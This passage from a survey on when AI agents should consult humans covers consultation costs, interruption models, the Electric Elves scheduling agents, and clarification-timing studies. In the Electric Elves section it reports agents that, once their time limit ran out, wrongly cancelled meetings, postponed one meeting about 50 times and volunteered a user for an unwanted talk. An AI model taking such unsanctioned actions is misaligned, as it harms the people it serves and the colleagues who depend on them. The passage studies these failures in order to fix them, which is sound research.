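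An agent that has been given a consultation cost should ask when v times the benefit of a correction exceeds that cost. If every correction has the same benefit B and every request the same cost c, the agent asks when v > c/B. A limit on missed support also sets a threshold on v, so it implies a value for c/B. In the example with 100 cases, a limit of 20% puts the threshold at v = 0.3, which implies that a request costs 30% of the benefit of a correction. A limit of 10% puts it at v = 0.1. A designer can show the user this implied ratio and ask whether it seems reasonable.

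The two approaches differ when the mix of cases changes. Suppose that the next week only 5 cases have v = 0.8, while 30 still have 0.3 and 65 have 0.1. Support would now help in about 20 cases instead of 30. To still miss only 20% of them, the agent has to ask in many cases where v is 0.1, and its requests rise from 47 to 61. An agent that asks whenever v is above a fixed threshold of 0.2 would make 50 requests in the first week and 35 in the second. The 20% limit makes the agent ask more often when its questions are less useful, which is hard to justify unless the user cares about the percentage itself.

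A penalty also lets the agent ask more often when mistakes become more serious. In the environmental case study *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026), the share of cases sent for human review rose from 1.7% to 44.0% as the penalty for a missed case rose from 1 to 500 times the penalty for a review. With a fixed limit on missed support, the agent would keep asking equally often unless someone changed the limit.

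Users may know roughly what share of avoidable mistakes they can accept without knowing how much a question burdens them, but they still have to define what counts as help. Kiyani and colleagues used two definitions for household plans and let Gemini-2.5-Flash decide for itself when to seek help. It missed 34% of the helpful cases when any improvement in the plan counted as help, and 51% when the plan made with help had to meet a fixed standard.

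### What equal counting leaves out

The framework treats all requests as equally burdensome, whether they take a user one click or a radiologist an hour. It also treats all missed benefits as equally serious. Suppose asking about a report has a 50% chance of preventing a typo that would lose 1 unit of utility, and asking about an invoice has a 10% chance of preventing a wrong payment that would lose 100. The expected benefits are 0.5 and 10. Under the framework, the agent would still ask about the report first. Kiyani and colleagues acknowledge that burdens and benefits can vary and leave this to future work.

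*Risk Is Not Review Value* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on the effect of equal counting. It simulates a reviewer who could check 144 of 720 answers, half of which were wrong. Choosing the answers most likely to be wrong led to about 43 corrections, because many of those errors were hard to fix from the available evidence. Ranking answers by how fixable and how serious each error was, as well as how likely, led to about 102. This supports Kiyani and colleagues' decision to consider whether support will help, not just whether the agent is wrong.

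But the ranking that led to more corrections also left more of the serious errors unreviewed, because these were usually harder to fix. In another comparison, Park and colleagues ranked answers by the chance of error and how easily it could be fixed, which led to 144 corrections. When they added seriousness to the ranking, the number fell to 120. The second ranking would look worse if judged only by the number of corrections, even if the corrected errors mattered more. The researchers assigned the scores for seriousness and fixability by type of error, so these effects may differ in size with real reviewers.

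Equal counting also leaves out the harm that support can do. When Qwen-2.5-7B received further medical findings, it corrected 10.6% of its diagnoses, but its accuracy fell from 37.4% to 36.9%, so it must have changed about 11% from right to wrong. The framework treats these new errors the same as cases where support made no difference, so an agent that follows it may seek support when the answer is more likely to get worse than better.

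The argument for a threshold still works if the burden and benefit of asking vary from case to case. The agent would rank cases by the expected net benefit of asking divided by the burden, and the limit would apply to the share of total benefit missed instead of the share of cases. The agent would have to know the relative seriousness of different mistakes and the relative burden of different requests, but the user would still not have to say how many questions a mistake is worth.

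## Delay, interruption and limited human attention

An agent has to estimate how much utility asking each question would lose, because calling a surgeon during an operation is more disruptive than emailing a clerk. Most of the loss comes from four sources. The user's task finishes later because the agent waits for an answer. The expert spends effort reading and answering the question. The expert also has to leave other work and get back into it afterwards. Finally, the delay may hold up other people, such as colleagues who can't start a meeting until they know whether the user is coming.

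Estimating these losses separately is useful because an agent can avoid some without avoiding others. If the agent finds the answer itself before the expert opens the question, the expert doesn't have to answer it, but the notification may already have broken their concentration. If the agent has other work to do while it waits, a slow reply may not delay the agent's work overall.

A user's utility function includes the expert's effort and other people's time only as far as the user cares about them. An agent that maximizes this function will therefore waste colleagues' time if its user doesn't mind wasting it. An organization that runs agents for all its staff may want each agent to maximize the whole team's utility instead.

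### Putting an interruption on the utility scale

Designers can estimate waiting and effort from past cases. If an expert usually replies after 40 minutes and spends 5 minutes on the answer, designers can convert both into utility using the user's weights on time and money. Interruption is harder to measure, so some researchers ask people to put a price on it. In *Bayesphone*, users label the interruption cost of each meeting in their calendar as high, medium or low. They then state how many dollars they would pay to avoid a ringing phone in each case.

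The agent often doesn't know which case applies, so it weights the cost of interrupting in each case by that case's probability. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the user would pay $10, $4 or $1 to avoid an interruption, and the agent gives these cases probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. The expected cost of interrupting is then $4.30. *Models of Attention in Computing and Communication*, by Horvitz, Kadie and colleagues, describes a Microsoft system that inferred such probabilities from the user's calendar, sounds in the room, a camera that tracked the user's head, and device activity.

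The system compared the value of alerting the user now with the value of letting the user find the message later, then subtracted the cost of the disruption. If an answer is worth $12 now and $9 after lunch, interrupting gains only $3, so the agent above should leave its question in the inbox. Horvitz and colleagues also describe a compromise in which a device sets a deadline for each message and tries to deliver it at a good moment before then.

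Questions also become more annoying as they accumulate. Jung (2010), in *Reasoning about Benefits and Costs of Interaction with Users*, sets out a formula by Cheng that allows for this:

bother = difficulty × attention × unwillingness + effect of recent questions

An easy question has a difficulty of 5, a medium one 10 and a hard one 20. The attention factor is 0.75 for a relaxed person, 1 for a neutral one and 1.25 for a busy one, and the unwillingness factor ranges from 0.5 to 2. To find the effect of recent questions, the agent multiplies each question's difficulty by 0.9 for every unit of time since it was asked, then adds up the results. It raises the total to the power 0.75 for a willing person and 1.25 for an unwilling one, and leaves it unchanged for anyone in between.

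For example, suppose a busy person received a hard question five time units ago and an easy one a single unit ago. Together these still count for 20 × 0.9⁵ + 5 × 0.9 ≈ 16.3. A new question of medium difficulty then has a bother of about 14 if the person is willing, 29 if neutral and 58 if unwilling. Cheng suggested these values rather than measuring them, and a designer must still decide how much utility a point of bother represents. Unlike a fixed penalty per question, the formula accounts for earlier interruptions, so the fifth question of the morning may not be worth asking even if the first was.

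Jung also describes how Fleming and Cohen account for experts who may never reply. If the probability of a reply is r and the agent would otherwise act alone, the expected gain from asking is r times the value of consulting. If the expert replies 60% of the time, asking for an answer worth 10 has an expected gain of 6, but the question interrupts the expert even if no reply comes.

### Why a single choice between asking and acting failed

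An agent that has asked a human for input and received no reply must decide what to do next, and this decision becomes more urgent if other people are waiting. In *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2002) describe learning this from Electric Elves, a system their research group at the University of Southern California used in its daily work.

Each member of the group had an agent called Friday. Friday rescheduled meetings, helped find speakers for research talks, ordered meals and posted its user's location on a web page. Its most frequent and most difficult judgment was whether the user would get to a meeting on time. Users could generally judge this better than Friday, so the user was also the expert. But users moved around and might not reply quickly.

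The first version of Friday learned from past examples when to ask its user and what to do when it didn't ask. Once it had asked, it waited indefinitely for a reply. Colleagues waited in the meeting room because the missing person's agent sent them no message. The researchers then added a time limit, so that Friday made the decision itself if the user hadn't replied within five minutes.

This worked better overall, but it led to some dramatic failures. One Friday agent wrongly cancelled a meeting with the division director. Another reached its time limit and wrongly cancelled the group's weekly research meeting. A third delayed the same meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time, and a fourth volunteered its user for a talk he was unwilling to give.

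The time limit forced Friday to make decisions it had assessed as beyond its ability, and it was no better able to make them after five minutes without a reply. A short postponement would have given the user more time to reply, and a mistaken postponement does much less harm than a mistaken cancellation. Friday also had to plan ahead, because one long delay bothers people less than 50 short ones.

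### Plans that ask, wait and take the decision back

Scerri and colleagues replaced the single choice with a transfer-of-control strategy, a plan for who controls the decision, for how long, and what the agent will do if no reply comes. They write H(5)A for a plan that gives the human five minutes and then has the agent decide. D stands for a step that gains time, such as postponing the meeting, so HDHA means ask, postpone, keep waiting for the human, and finally decide.

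The expected utility of a plan depends on how good each party's decision is likely to be, when a reply might come, and how much waiting loses. Let Q_H and Q_A be the expected utilities of the human's and the agent's decisions, leaving out any loss from waiting. Let P(t) be the probability density of a reply at time t, and W(t) the utility lost if nobody decides until t. If the agent asks, waits until time T and then decides, its expected utility is

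EU = ∫₀ᵀ P(t) [Q_H − W(t)] dt + P(no reply by T) × [Q_A − W(T)]

The integral covers every moment at which the reply could arrive in time. The last term covers the case where it doesn't.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the user's decision is worth 10 units and the agent's is worth 4. A user who hasn't yet replied has a 50% chance of replying in each five-minute period. Keeping colleagues waiting loses 1 unit in the first period, 2 in the second, 4 in the third and so on, doubling until the meeting would have ended after an hour. For simplicity, assume that any reply arrives at the end of a period.

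If the agent waits up to ten minutes, the user replies in the first period with probability 0.5, for a utility of 10 − 1 = 9. The user replies in the second with probability 0.25, for 10 − 3 = 7. Otherwise the agent decides, for 4 − 3 = 1. The expected utility is 0.5 × 9 + 0.25 × 7 + 0.25 × 1 = 6.5. The other plans work the same way:

| Plan | Expected utility |
|---|---|
| Decide immediately | 4 |
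| Ask, decide after 5 minutes | 6 |
| Ask, decide after 10 minutes | 6.5 |
| Ask, decide after 15 minutes | 6.25 |
| Ask and wait however long it takes | −2 |

Each further period of waiting has a 50% chance of replacing a decision worth 4 with one worth 10, an average gain of 3. Waiting loses less than 3 in each of the first two periods and more than 3 in the third, so the agent should take the decision back after ten minutes. If waiting lost only 2 in every period, the agent should never take the decision back. Scerri and colleagues show that this holds generally when the loss from waiting doesn't accelerate and the user's chance of replying stays constant. A time limit is useful when the loss accelerates or a reply becomes less likely.

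### Buying time

Postponing a meeting sets the clock back. Suppose the agent does this at time s, the postponement moves the clock back by d, and making the change loses D. By a later time t, the total loss is

W(s) + [W(t − d) − W(s − d)] + D

In the example, the agent can postpone the meeting by ten minutes if the user hasn't replied after the first ten. Waiting through the next two periods then loses 1 and 2 units again, instead of 4 and 8. Not counting the 3 units already lost, the expected utility from that point is 6.5 − D if the agent postpones and waits up to ten more minutes, and 4 if it decides at once. Postponing is therefore worthwhile if D is less than 2.5. If D is 1, the expected utility of the whole plan rises from 6.5 to about 6.9.

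If every postponement lost only 1, the agent would do best to keep postponing, like the Friday that delayed a meeting almost 50 times. In practice, each new delay annoys people more than the last. If the second postponement lost 3 in the example, the agent should postpone only once. Friday's later utility function included rising losses like these and ruled out a fourth postponement.

Giving the user more time to reply is most useful when the chance of a reply is moderate. A user who almost never replies probably won't use the extra time, and one who replies quickly doesn't need it.

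The agent can also use the time to consult someone else. In a plan that Jung takes from Cheng, an agent rescheduling a talk asks the team leader whether an early date or the speaker's convenience matters more. The agent chooses the time itself if the leader says an early date, and otherwise passes the decision to the speaker. Jung adapted such plans to hospital emergency rooms, where the agent makes a new plan if a specialist refuses, because by then it may know more about who is free.

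### Electric Elves in daily use

Friday chose a plan using a Markov decision process, a model that gives the best next action for every situation the agent might reach. Each meeting's model had about 2,800 situations, which differed in the time, the user's location, any reply so far and the number of earlier delays. The average reply took five minutes when the user was at a workstation and an hour when Friday had to use a handheld device. Users took about two days to decide whether to give a talk.

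Scerri and colleagues used these figures, and rough values for the other quantities, to estimate the expected utility of several plans. The user participated actively in the small meeting and passively in the large one.

| Meeting and user's location | Act alone | Ask, then act | Ask, postpone, then act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, in the office | 14.8 | 41.9 | 42.05 |
| Small, away from the department | 14.8 | 31.4 | 28.0 |
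| Large, in the office | 14.6 | 30.74 | 30.65 |
| Large, away from the department | 14.6 | 14.6 | 7.7 |

Asking and waiting indefinitely was far worse in every row, with an expected utility of −277 at best. When the user was away from a large meeting, asking was no better than acting alone, because a reply would probably come too late.

Ten people used the system heavily from June to December 2000, and the agents ran day and night, monitoring nearly 700 meetings. Most users had about half of their meetings delayed, and the agent usually decided at least half of those delays on its own. The group sent very few emails about late meetings. After the researchers introduced the new plans, the agents never repeated the earlier disasters, and their remaining mistakes were typically asking a few minutes too soon.

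This is good evidence that planning ahead fixed the failures that had prompted it. However, the deployment had no comparison group, so it doesn't show how much time the agents saved. Using Friday also had drawbacks that the utility function didn't include. Users felt they had less privacy, and some arrived a minute or two early in case their agent decided they were late and delayed the meeting.

When the researchers varied the loss from changing a meeting's time, Friday asked in the most situations when this loss was moderate. If the loss was very small, Friday could postpone the meeting without asking, since a mistake hardly mattered. If it was very large, Friday could be confident that it shouldn't postpone. In between, the right choice depended on facts that only the user knew. Friday also asked the most questions when the loss from keeping colleagues waiting was moderate, partly because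 it couldn't risk a slow reply when that loss was high. These results describe the plans Friday would follow, not experiments with users, but they show that a larger potential loss doesn't always make asking more worthwhile.

Users could also impose constraints, which worked like the hard constraints on permission described earlier. They could forbid an action in certain situations, or forbid or require a situation. Some users forbade Friday from moving meetings to lunchtime. Others made it ask whenever they were in their office at the time of a meeting, because they knew they would always reply. The planning method also ruled out any earlier step that might lead Friday into a forbidden situation.

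The users had 10 different constraints between them, which together removed 1,180 of 2,760 situations from one version of the model and cut planning time by 28%. A constraint is easier to state than a utility or a probability of replying, and it takes effect immediately. Even with all 10, Friday had many possible plans to choose from, so constraints could not replace the utility function.

### Several agents sharing one person

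Friday planned each decision separately, but a user who receives five questions at once will answer each more slowly. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask*, model this problem for a person who has given several agents a task each. Every task lacks one fact, such as the latest acceptable delivery date for a purchase. In each period, an agent can search the records for the missing fact, do work that doesn't depend on it, or wait. It can also send the person a question, keep searching, and withdraw the question if it finds the answer first. The person is available in only some periods and answers at most one question in each.

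The model subtracts utility separately for each period of delay, each search, each notification and each answer. If the agent withdraws a question in time, the model subtracts utility for the notification but not for the answer.

An agent that keeps searching without success should become less hopeful. If the records contain the fact with probability p, and a search finds a recorded fact with probability α, the chance that the next search succeeds after k failures is

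q(k) = pα(1 − α)^k / [1 − p + p(1 − α)^k]

The denominator is the probability that the first k searches all fail, either because the fact isn't there or because the agent missed it each time. The numerator is the probability that the fact is there and the agent finds it after missing it k times. With p = 0.6 and α = 0.5, the chance of success is 0.30 for the first search, 0.21 for the second if the first failed, and 0.14 for the third if the first two failed.

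Suppose the agent has sent its question, has no other work, and the person is away. Let w be the cost of a period's delay, η the cost of an answer, c the cost of a search and a the chance that the person is available in any period. Another search is worthwhile when

q(k) × (η + w/a) > c

because success saves the person's answer and an average wait of 1/a periods. With w = η = 1, a = 0.5 and c = 0.1, the agent should stop after five failures. How soon it should ask depends on the cost of a notification. If this is 1.5 or less, the agent should ask at once and search while it waits. If it is 8, it should search three times before asking.

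### Why other work can be a reason to ask sooner

It might seem that an agent with other work can afford to put off its question. But the person can answer while the agent works, whereas searching takes up the agent's own time. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, a period of delay, a notification and an answer each cost 1, and a search costs 0.1. The person is available half the time. The records contain the fact with probability 0.5, and one search settles whether they do. The expected costs are:

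| Other work | Search first, ask if that fails | Ask first, search if the person is away |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.10 | 3.30 |
| One period | 3.60 | 3.55 |

The agent should search first if it has no other work, but ask first if it has one period of work left, because an immediate answer would let it finish the task in a single period. The chance that the person has to answer then rises from 50% to 75%. The saving is small here, but across a wider range of settings with repeated searches, an extra period of work increased the best expected number of answers in at least 88% of cases.

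Letting the agent withdraw a question can have the same effect. In the second row, an agent that had to stop searching once it asked would do better to search first. If it can withdraw the question, the total cost falls from 3.60 to 3.55, even though the person answers more often. A manager who judged agents only by how rarely they ask would prefer the worse plan in both cases.

### Why the order of answers depends on all the tasks

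Wang and colleagues use a three-task example to prove that no score based on a question's urgency and the agent's chance of finding the answer always ranks waiting questions in the optimal order for a person to answer. Each period of delay carries a penalty of 4 for task A, 1 for task B and 0.5 for task C. A search has a 75% chance of finding the fact needed for task A and a 10% chance for task B, but only the person can supply the fact for task C. The person is always available, and the other penalties are small.

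| Tasks waiting | Total cost if A comes first | Total cost if B comes first |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 6.100 | 6.135 |
| A, B and C | 7.650 | 7.360 |

With only two tasks, the person should answer A first because it is more urgent. When C is added, the person should answer B first. If the person answers B while A's agent searches, there is a 75% chance that A will no longer need an answer, in which case the person can go straight to C. Nothing about A or B has changed, so no score based on each task alone can give the right order in both cases.

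The best plan becomes too large to calculate as tasks are added, so Wang and colleagues use an approximation called the Pairwise Coordination Policy. It starts from the cost of each task if it had the person to itself. For every pair, it then adds the extra cost of sharing the person:

estimated cost = sum of V_i + sum over pairs of (V_ij − V_i − V_j)

V_i is the lowest expected cost of task i alone, and V_ij is the lowest expected cost of tasks i and j together. The extra cost of two tasks sharing one person is therefore V_ij − V_i − V_j. If both tasks can only wait for the person, who is available in each period with probability a, this extra cost is the smaller of the two per-period delay costs divided by a. For example, with delay costs of 4 and 1 and a = 0.5, the extra cost is 1/0.5 = 2, because the less urgent task waits two more periods on average. In each period, the policy chooses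 the actions with the lowest sum of immediate cost and estimated future cost.

Wang and colleagues tested the policy on 864 synthetic cases with three or four tasks each, small enough to solve exactly. The policy's cost exceeded the minimum by 0.07% on average and 1.87% at worst. A version that ignored the effect of sharing exceeded it by 1.24% on average and 21% at worst. The policy's cost was also 18% lower on average than that of always asking about the most urgent task first, and 29% lower than that of having each agent search once before asking.

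Allowing for sharing therefore made little difference in most small cases. It mattered more with more tasks, and in simulations with 48 tasks it lowered costs by an average of 12%. The policy depends on good estimates of how often the person is available. When the estimate was 0.2 too low, the version that ignored sharing did better on average.

They then had a language model, gpt-6.1-sol, carry out purchasing tasks in groups of four. Each agent had to choose the cheapest supplier that could deliver in time, without knowing the deadline. A search returned six documents, which might or might not include the real deadline among outdated drafts and requirements for other purchases. The average costs over 10 groups in each setting were:

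| Person available | Cost of a search | Pairwise policy | Ignoring sharing | Always ask | Search once, then ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 0.1 | 12.6 | 12.9 | 13.4 | 20.1 |
| Always | 1.5 | 13.4 | 13.4 | 13.4 | 25.3 |
| 25% of the time | 0.1 | 31.5 | 33.1 | 42.1 | 44.5 |
| 25% of the time | 1.5 | 40.3 | 46.6 | 46.6 | 45.4 |

Sharing made the most difference when the person was rarely available and searching took a lot of effort. Under those conditions, a search was not worthwhile for the agent that made it, but it often was for the group, because a successful search left the person free to help the other agents. Results varied widely between groups, though the average saving was close to the model's prediction.

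The language model made no mistakes in any of these tasks, but the policy decided when to ask, and a program stood in for the person. The experiment therefore tests how questions are coordinated rather than the language model's judgement. Wang and colleagues also assume that every answer is correct and that an agent never acts on a guess. Without the option to guess, their model can be used to decide when to ask and whom to answer first, but not when an agent should act alone and risk being wrong.

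### When a clarification arrives too late

An agent that does act on a guess may have to undo its work when the answer comes. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, express this as a limit on the value of a late answer:

value at time t ≤ value at the start × (1 − C(t))

C(t) is the share of the agent's total work that depends on the missing information, is already done by time t, and can't be undone. C was expected to rise quickly when the agent doesn't know the goal, since nearly every step depends on it, and more slowly when the agent doesn't know which data to use.

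To measure the effect, the researchers removed information from tasks and gave it back at set points. They used 84 versions of tasks from three benchmarks, MCP-Atlas (using software tools), TheAgentCompany (simulated office work) and SWE-Bench Pro (repairing code). They tested four language models on MCP-Atlas and three on the other benchmarks, with more than 6,000 runs in all. Each model attempted each task three times per condition. The conditions were full instructions, incomplete instructions, and incomplete instructions with the missing information supplied after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the steps the model normally took with full instructions. The agents could not ask for anything themselves.

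The table gives the share of cases in which at least one of the three attempts succeeded.

| Benchmark and missing information | Full instructions | Never supplied | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas, goal | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| MCP-Atlas, data | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| TheAgentCompany, goal | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
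| TheAgentCompany, data | 0.29 | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, goal | 0.83 | 0.46 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, data | 0.83 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.75 |

On MCP-Atlas, learning the goal early nearly doubled the success rate, while learning it halfway through barely helped. If one success in three attempts were worth 100 units of utility and asking reduced it by 10, asking about the goal 10% of the way through would give a net gain of 28 units, because the answer adds 38. Halfway through, the answer adds only 4, so asking would give a net loss of 6.

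The pattern was much weaker elsewhere. In code repair, clarifying the goal after 90% of the steps still raised the success rate from 0.46 to 0.71, perhaps because an agent can often rewrite code. On TheAgentCompany, the models usually failed even with full instructions, and the timing of goal information made no reliable difference. According to the paper's abstract, any clarification after the midpoint leaves the agent worse off than never asking, but the code-repair results for goals and data contradict this. Many of the groups were also small. The MCP-Atlas results for goals, for example, came from only 18 combinations of task and model.

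Late answers did waste more work. One measure of the waste is the share of steps taken before the answer that did not appear in runs with full instructions. On TheAgentCompany, this share rose from zero when the answer came 10% of the way through the run to 22% when it came 90% of the way through. These figures are upper limits, because some of those steps may have helped the agent understand the task.

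Gulati and colleagues also let three models ask questions freely in 300 sessions on TheAgentCompany. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions, and its first question came 43% of the way through on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, first asking halfway through on average, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. The researchers conclude that the models ask too late about goals. The evidence for this comes mainly from MCP-Atlas, because getting information about the goal earlier did not help on TheAgentCompany, where they observed the models' questions.

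## Asking when the agent is unsure what the user wants

In the rover calculations, the agent knew how much weight the user gave to time and safety and was unsure only about the rocks. A designer can find these weights by interviewing the user beforehand, but interviews leave gaps, and many agents serve people whom nobody has interviewed. In those cases, the agent can treat the user's utility function as another unknown and assign a probability to each function the user might have. It can also ask the user, who is the expert on this kind of question, before acting.

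### Acting on the average utility function

Chajewska, Koller and Parr (2000), in *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation*, applied this idea to medical decisions. If the agent has to act without learning more, it can average its candidate utility functions into one. Let P(s | x) be the probability of outcome s after action x, and suppose the agent's beliefs about the world and about the user are independent. Then

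average EU(x) = sum over outcomes of P(s | x) × average utility of s

If utility is additive and the objectives' scales are fixed, the agent can average the possible utility functions by averaging their weights. As Cohn, Durfee and Singh (2011) point out in *Comparing Action-Query Strategies in Semi-Autonomous Agents*, this works only if utility is linear in the weights. It generally fails for the multiplicative formula with three or more objectives, so the agent must average the utility of each outcome instead.

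Suppose the rover's user is equally likely to put a weight of 0.4 or 0.9 on time, with the rest on safety. The other invented numbers stay the same, and no one can tell the agent about the rocks.

| Weight on time | EU of crossing | EU of detour | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.688 | 0.84 | Detour |
| 0.9 | 0.798 | 0.64 | Cross |
| 0.65 (average) | 0.743 | 0.74 | Cross |

If the rover acts on the average weight, it crosses, and its expected utility is 0.743. If it learns the user's weight first, it detours for one kind of user and crosses for the other, which gives an expected utility of (0.84 + 0.798) / 2 = 0.819. Knowing the weight raises expected utility by 0.076. Each hour of delay lowers it by 0.0325 on average, so the rover could wait about 2.3 hours for the answer before the delay cancels the gain.

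An agent certain that the weight was 0.65 would also cross, but it would gain nothing by asking. If the weight were equally likely to be 0.6 or 0.7, the average would again be 0.65, and the answer would be worth only 0.014. The agent acts on the average weight, but the spread around it can make asking valuable if the possible weights call for different actions. If the weight could only be 0.1 or 0.3, the agent would detour either way, so it wouldn't need to ask.

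### How the candidates are scaled against each other

The unit of utility is arbitrary. This is harmless when the agent has only one candidate utility function, but when the agent averages several, the choice of units determines how much each one counts. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020) gives the example of two moral theories, one measured in "utils" and the other in "micro-utils". The second theory dominates the average because its smaller unit makes its numbers a million times larger.

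In the calculation above, the difference between the best outcome (arriving safely at once) and the worst (arriving damaged after 20 hours) counts equally under both candidate functions. The designer could instead assume that an hour matters equally under both, and multiply the second function by 0.4/0.9, or that a safe arrival matters equally, and multiply it by 0.6/0.1.

| What matters equally under both candidates | Choice without asking | Longest worthwhile delay to learn the weight |
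|---|---|---|
| The full range from worst to best | Cross | 2.3 hours |
| One hour | Detour | 1.8 hours |
| Safe arrival | Cross | 0.5 hours |

The rows describe the same two sets of preferences with the same probabilities, yet they lead to different conclusions about what the agent should do and how long it should wait for an answer. Boutilier (2003) examines this sensitivity and the conditions under which averaging over utility functions gives sensible decisions. The user's choices cannot determine which row to use. If the user's weight is 0.4, their choices can reveal how they value an hour against a damaged rover, but not how their utilities compare with the ones they would have had at 0.9.

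The usual approach, described by Braziunas and Boutilier (2012), is to give the best outcome a utility of 1 and the worst a utility of 0 under every candidate utility function. This is only a choice of units when there is a single utility function, but doing it for several means assuming that every possible user has the same amount at stake between those two outcomes.

Philosophers face the same problem when they compare people or moral theories. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* (2020) argues for scaling each function so that its utilities have the same variance, because this best gives each function equal influence. It also argues against rescaling separately for each decision. With only two options, that would make the gap between them equally large under every candidate, so the agent would choose the option more likely to be the better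 one. Suppose three equally probable candidates rank three options from best to worst as A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. The agent would then choose A over B, B over C, and C over A, because each choice has a two-thirds probability of being the better of the pair. The paper therefore recommends setting the scale once, across all the decisions the agent might face. However, *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, a post by a researcher who worked on these methods, concedes that the search for a principled method failed in a certain sense.

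Another option is to measure everything in money, as *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems* (Boutilier, 2002) suggests for readers troubled by the scaling problem. The candidates then differ in the dollar value they give to an hour or an undamaged rover. This is reasonable for one user whose finances the designer knows, because a dollar probably matters about as much to that user under either candidate. It is less reasonable when the candidates represent different people, some rich and some poor.

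A designer can also check whether the choice of scale changes the decision to ask. In the table, a question that delays the rover by 20 minutes is worth asking on all three scales, and one that delays it by 3 hours is worth asking on none. The designer has to justify choosing one scale over another only for delays between about half an hour and 2.3 hours.

### Finding out what a patient wants

Chajewska and colleagues tested their method on prenatal diagnosis. A pregnant woman can have one of two tests for chromosomal abnormalities such as Down's syndrome, or no test. Both tests carry a risk of miscarriage, and the one with the higher risk is more accurate and available earlier. She may later have to decide whether to end the pregnancy. The best choice depends heavily on how she regards a miscarriage and the birth of a child with Down's syndrome, but clinicians often applied one utility function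 to everyone, which led to the advice that all women over 35 should have a test.

The program starts with a belief based on other women's utility functions, all scaled from 0 for the worst outcome to 1 for the best. It finds the best plan under the current belief and estimates how much utility the woman would lose, on average, because the program doesn't know her exact preferences. If the expected loss is below a set limit, it recommends the plan. Otherwise it asks the question with the highest value of information, updates its belief and repeats. Each question is whether she would prefer a given outcome for certain or a gamble between the best and worst outcomes.

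The researchers had utility functions from 51 women and tested the program on those it had not learned from. Although the model had 108 outcomes, the program asked only 2.3 to 3.9 questions on average, depending on the mother's age, under the looser of two limits on expected loss. The average loss was 0.01 to 0.04. Under the stricter limit, it asked 5.9 to 9.0 questions, and the average loss was 0.001 to 0.015. The questions were fairly easy to answer because the odds in the gamble were usually far from the point where the woman would find the two options equally good.

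An agent may need only a small part of a utility function to make a good decision. Some individual results were poor despite the good averages, including one case with the looser limit that ended with a loss of 0.28. The tests also used recorded preferences, whereas Chajewska and colleagues note that many people answer questions about their preferences inconsistently, even after training.

### Expected Myopic Gain

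An agent that takes many actions in a row has to consider how an answer would change its whole plan. *Selecting Operator Queries using Expected Myopic Gain* (Cohn, Maxim and colleagues, 2010) presents a method for this. The agent has a probability distribution over Markov decision processes, which describe what each action might lead to and how much reward the user attaches to each situation. The agent can ask about either.

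For each possible answer, the agent updates its belief and finds the best new plan. The gain from the answer is

gain = value of the new plan under the new belief − value of the old plan under the new belief

Both values use the new belief, because an answer can be bad news and still be useful. If an agent learns that its destination is worth less than it thought, it expects less than before, but it can now go somewhere better. In the rover example, learning that the weight on time is 0.9 gains nothing, because the agent was going to cross anyway. Learning that the weight is 0.4 gains 0.84 − 0.688 = 0.152. The average gain is 0.076, as before.

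For each question, the agent averages the gain over the possible answers and subtracts the consultation cost. It asks the question with the highest result, if that result is positive. This method is called myopic because the agent looks only one question ahead. Cohn and colleagues prove that it is optimal if the agent can ask exactly one question, must ask it now, and never changes its plan again after hearing the answer.

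They tested the method in two small simulated worlds, a branching path with two steps and a grid of nine squares. In each, the agent could ask about the effects of an action or about the reward in a particular place. The table shows how much one answer improved the agent's plan on average. The last column shows the improvement from the single question that worked best across all the simulated cases. No agent could have known beforehand which question that would be.

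| World and type of question | Random question | Expected Myopic Gain | Best question in hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path, effects of actions | 0.0137 | 0.0202 | 0.0203 |
| Path, rewards | 0.0530 | 0.0576 | 0.0586 |
| Grid, effects of actions | 0.382 | 0.715 | 0.740 |
| Grid, rewards | 0.851 | 1.23 | 1.34 |

Each figure is also the highest consultation cost at which the question would be worth asking. On the path, a random question about rewards did nearly as well as a carefully chosen one, so choosing carefully would hardly be worth the computing time. On the grid, the choice of question clearly mattered.

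The method also did well when the researchers broke its assumptions. When the agent could ask two questions, choosing them one at a time did about as well as the best fixed pair, and sometimes better, because the agent could use the first answer to choose the second question. Looking only one question ahead can still fail badly when only a combination of answers would change the decision, as with the user name and password in the earlier example.

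An agent can overestimate the value of asking if it will get other information anyway. On the path, the method estimated the value of a question about actions at 0.0212. The question added only 0.0164 when the agent unexpectedly received one other piece of information for free, and 0.0121 when it received two. At a consultation cost of 0.015, the agent would ask in all three cases, but it should not ask in the last.

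Waiting can also make a question more useful. Cohn and colleagues had the agent delay its question until some possible answer would change its next action. For questions about the effects of actions on the grid, this raised the average gain from 0.715 to 0.869, because the agent could first see which dangerous square it had ended up near. For questions about rewards, waiting made no difference. An agent that doesn't know where to go needs to ask before it sets off. This fits Gulati and colleagues' finding that late information about goals was of little use in tasks with software tools.

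### Asking about what matters most

An agent can often choose a question faster by looking for the one that most reduces its uncertainty than by looking for the one with the highest gain. The drawback is that some uncertainty, such as the exact length of the rover's detour, hardly affects what the agent should do. Cohn (2016), in *Maximizing Expected Value of Information in Decision Problems*, gives the example of a program that recommends homes in Boston, where the user's unknown feelings about high altitudes would hardly affect the recommendation.

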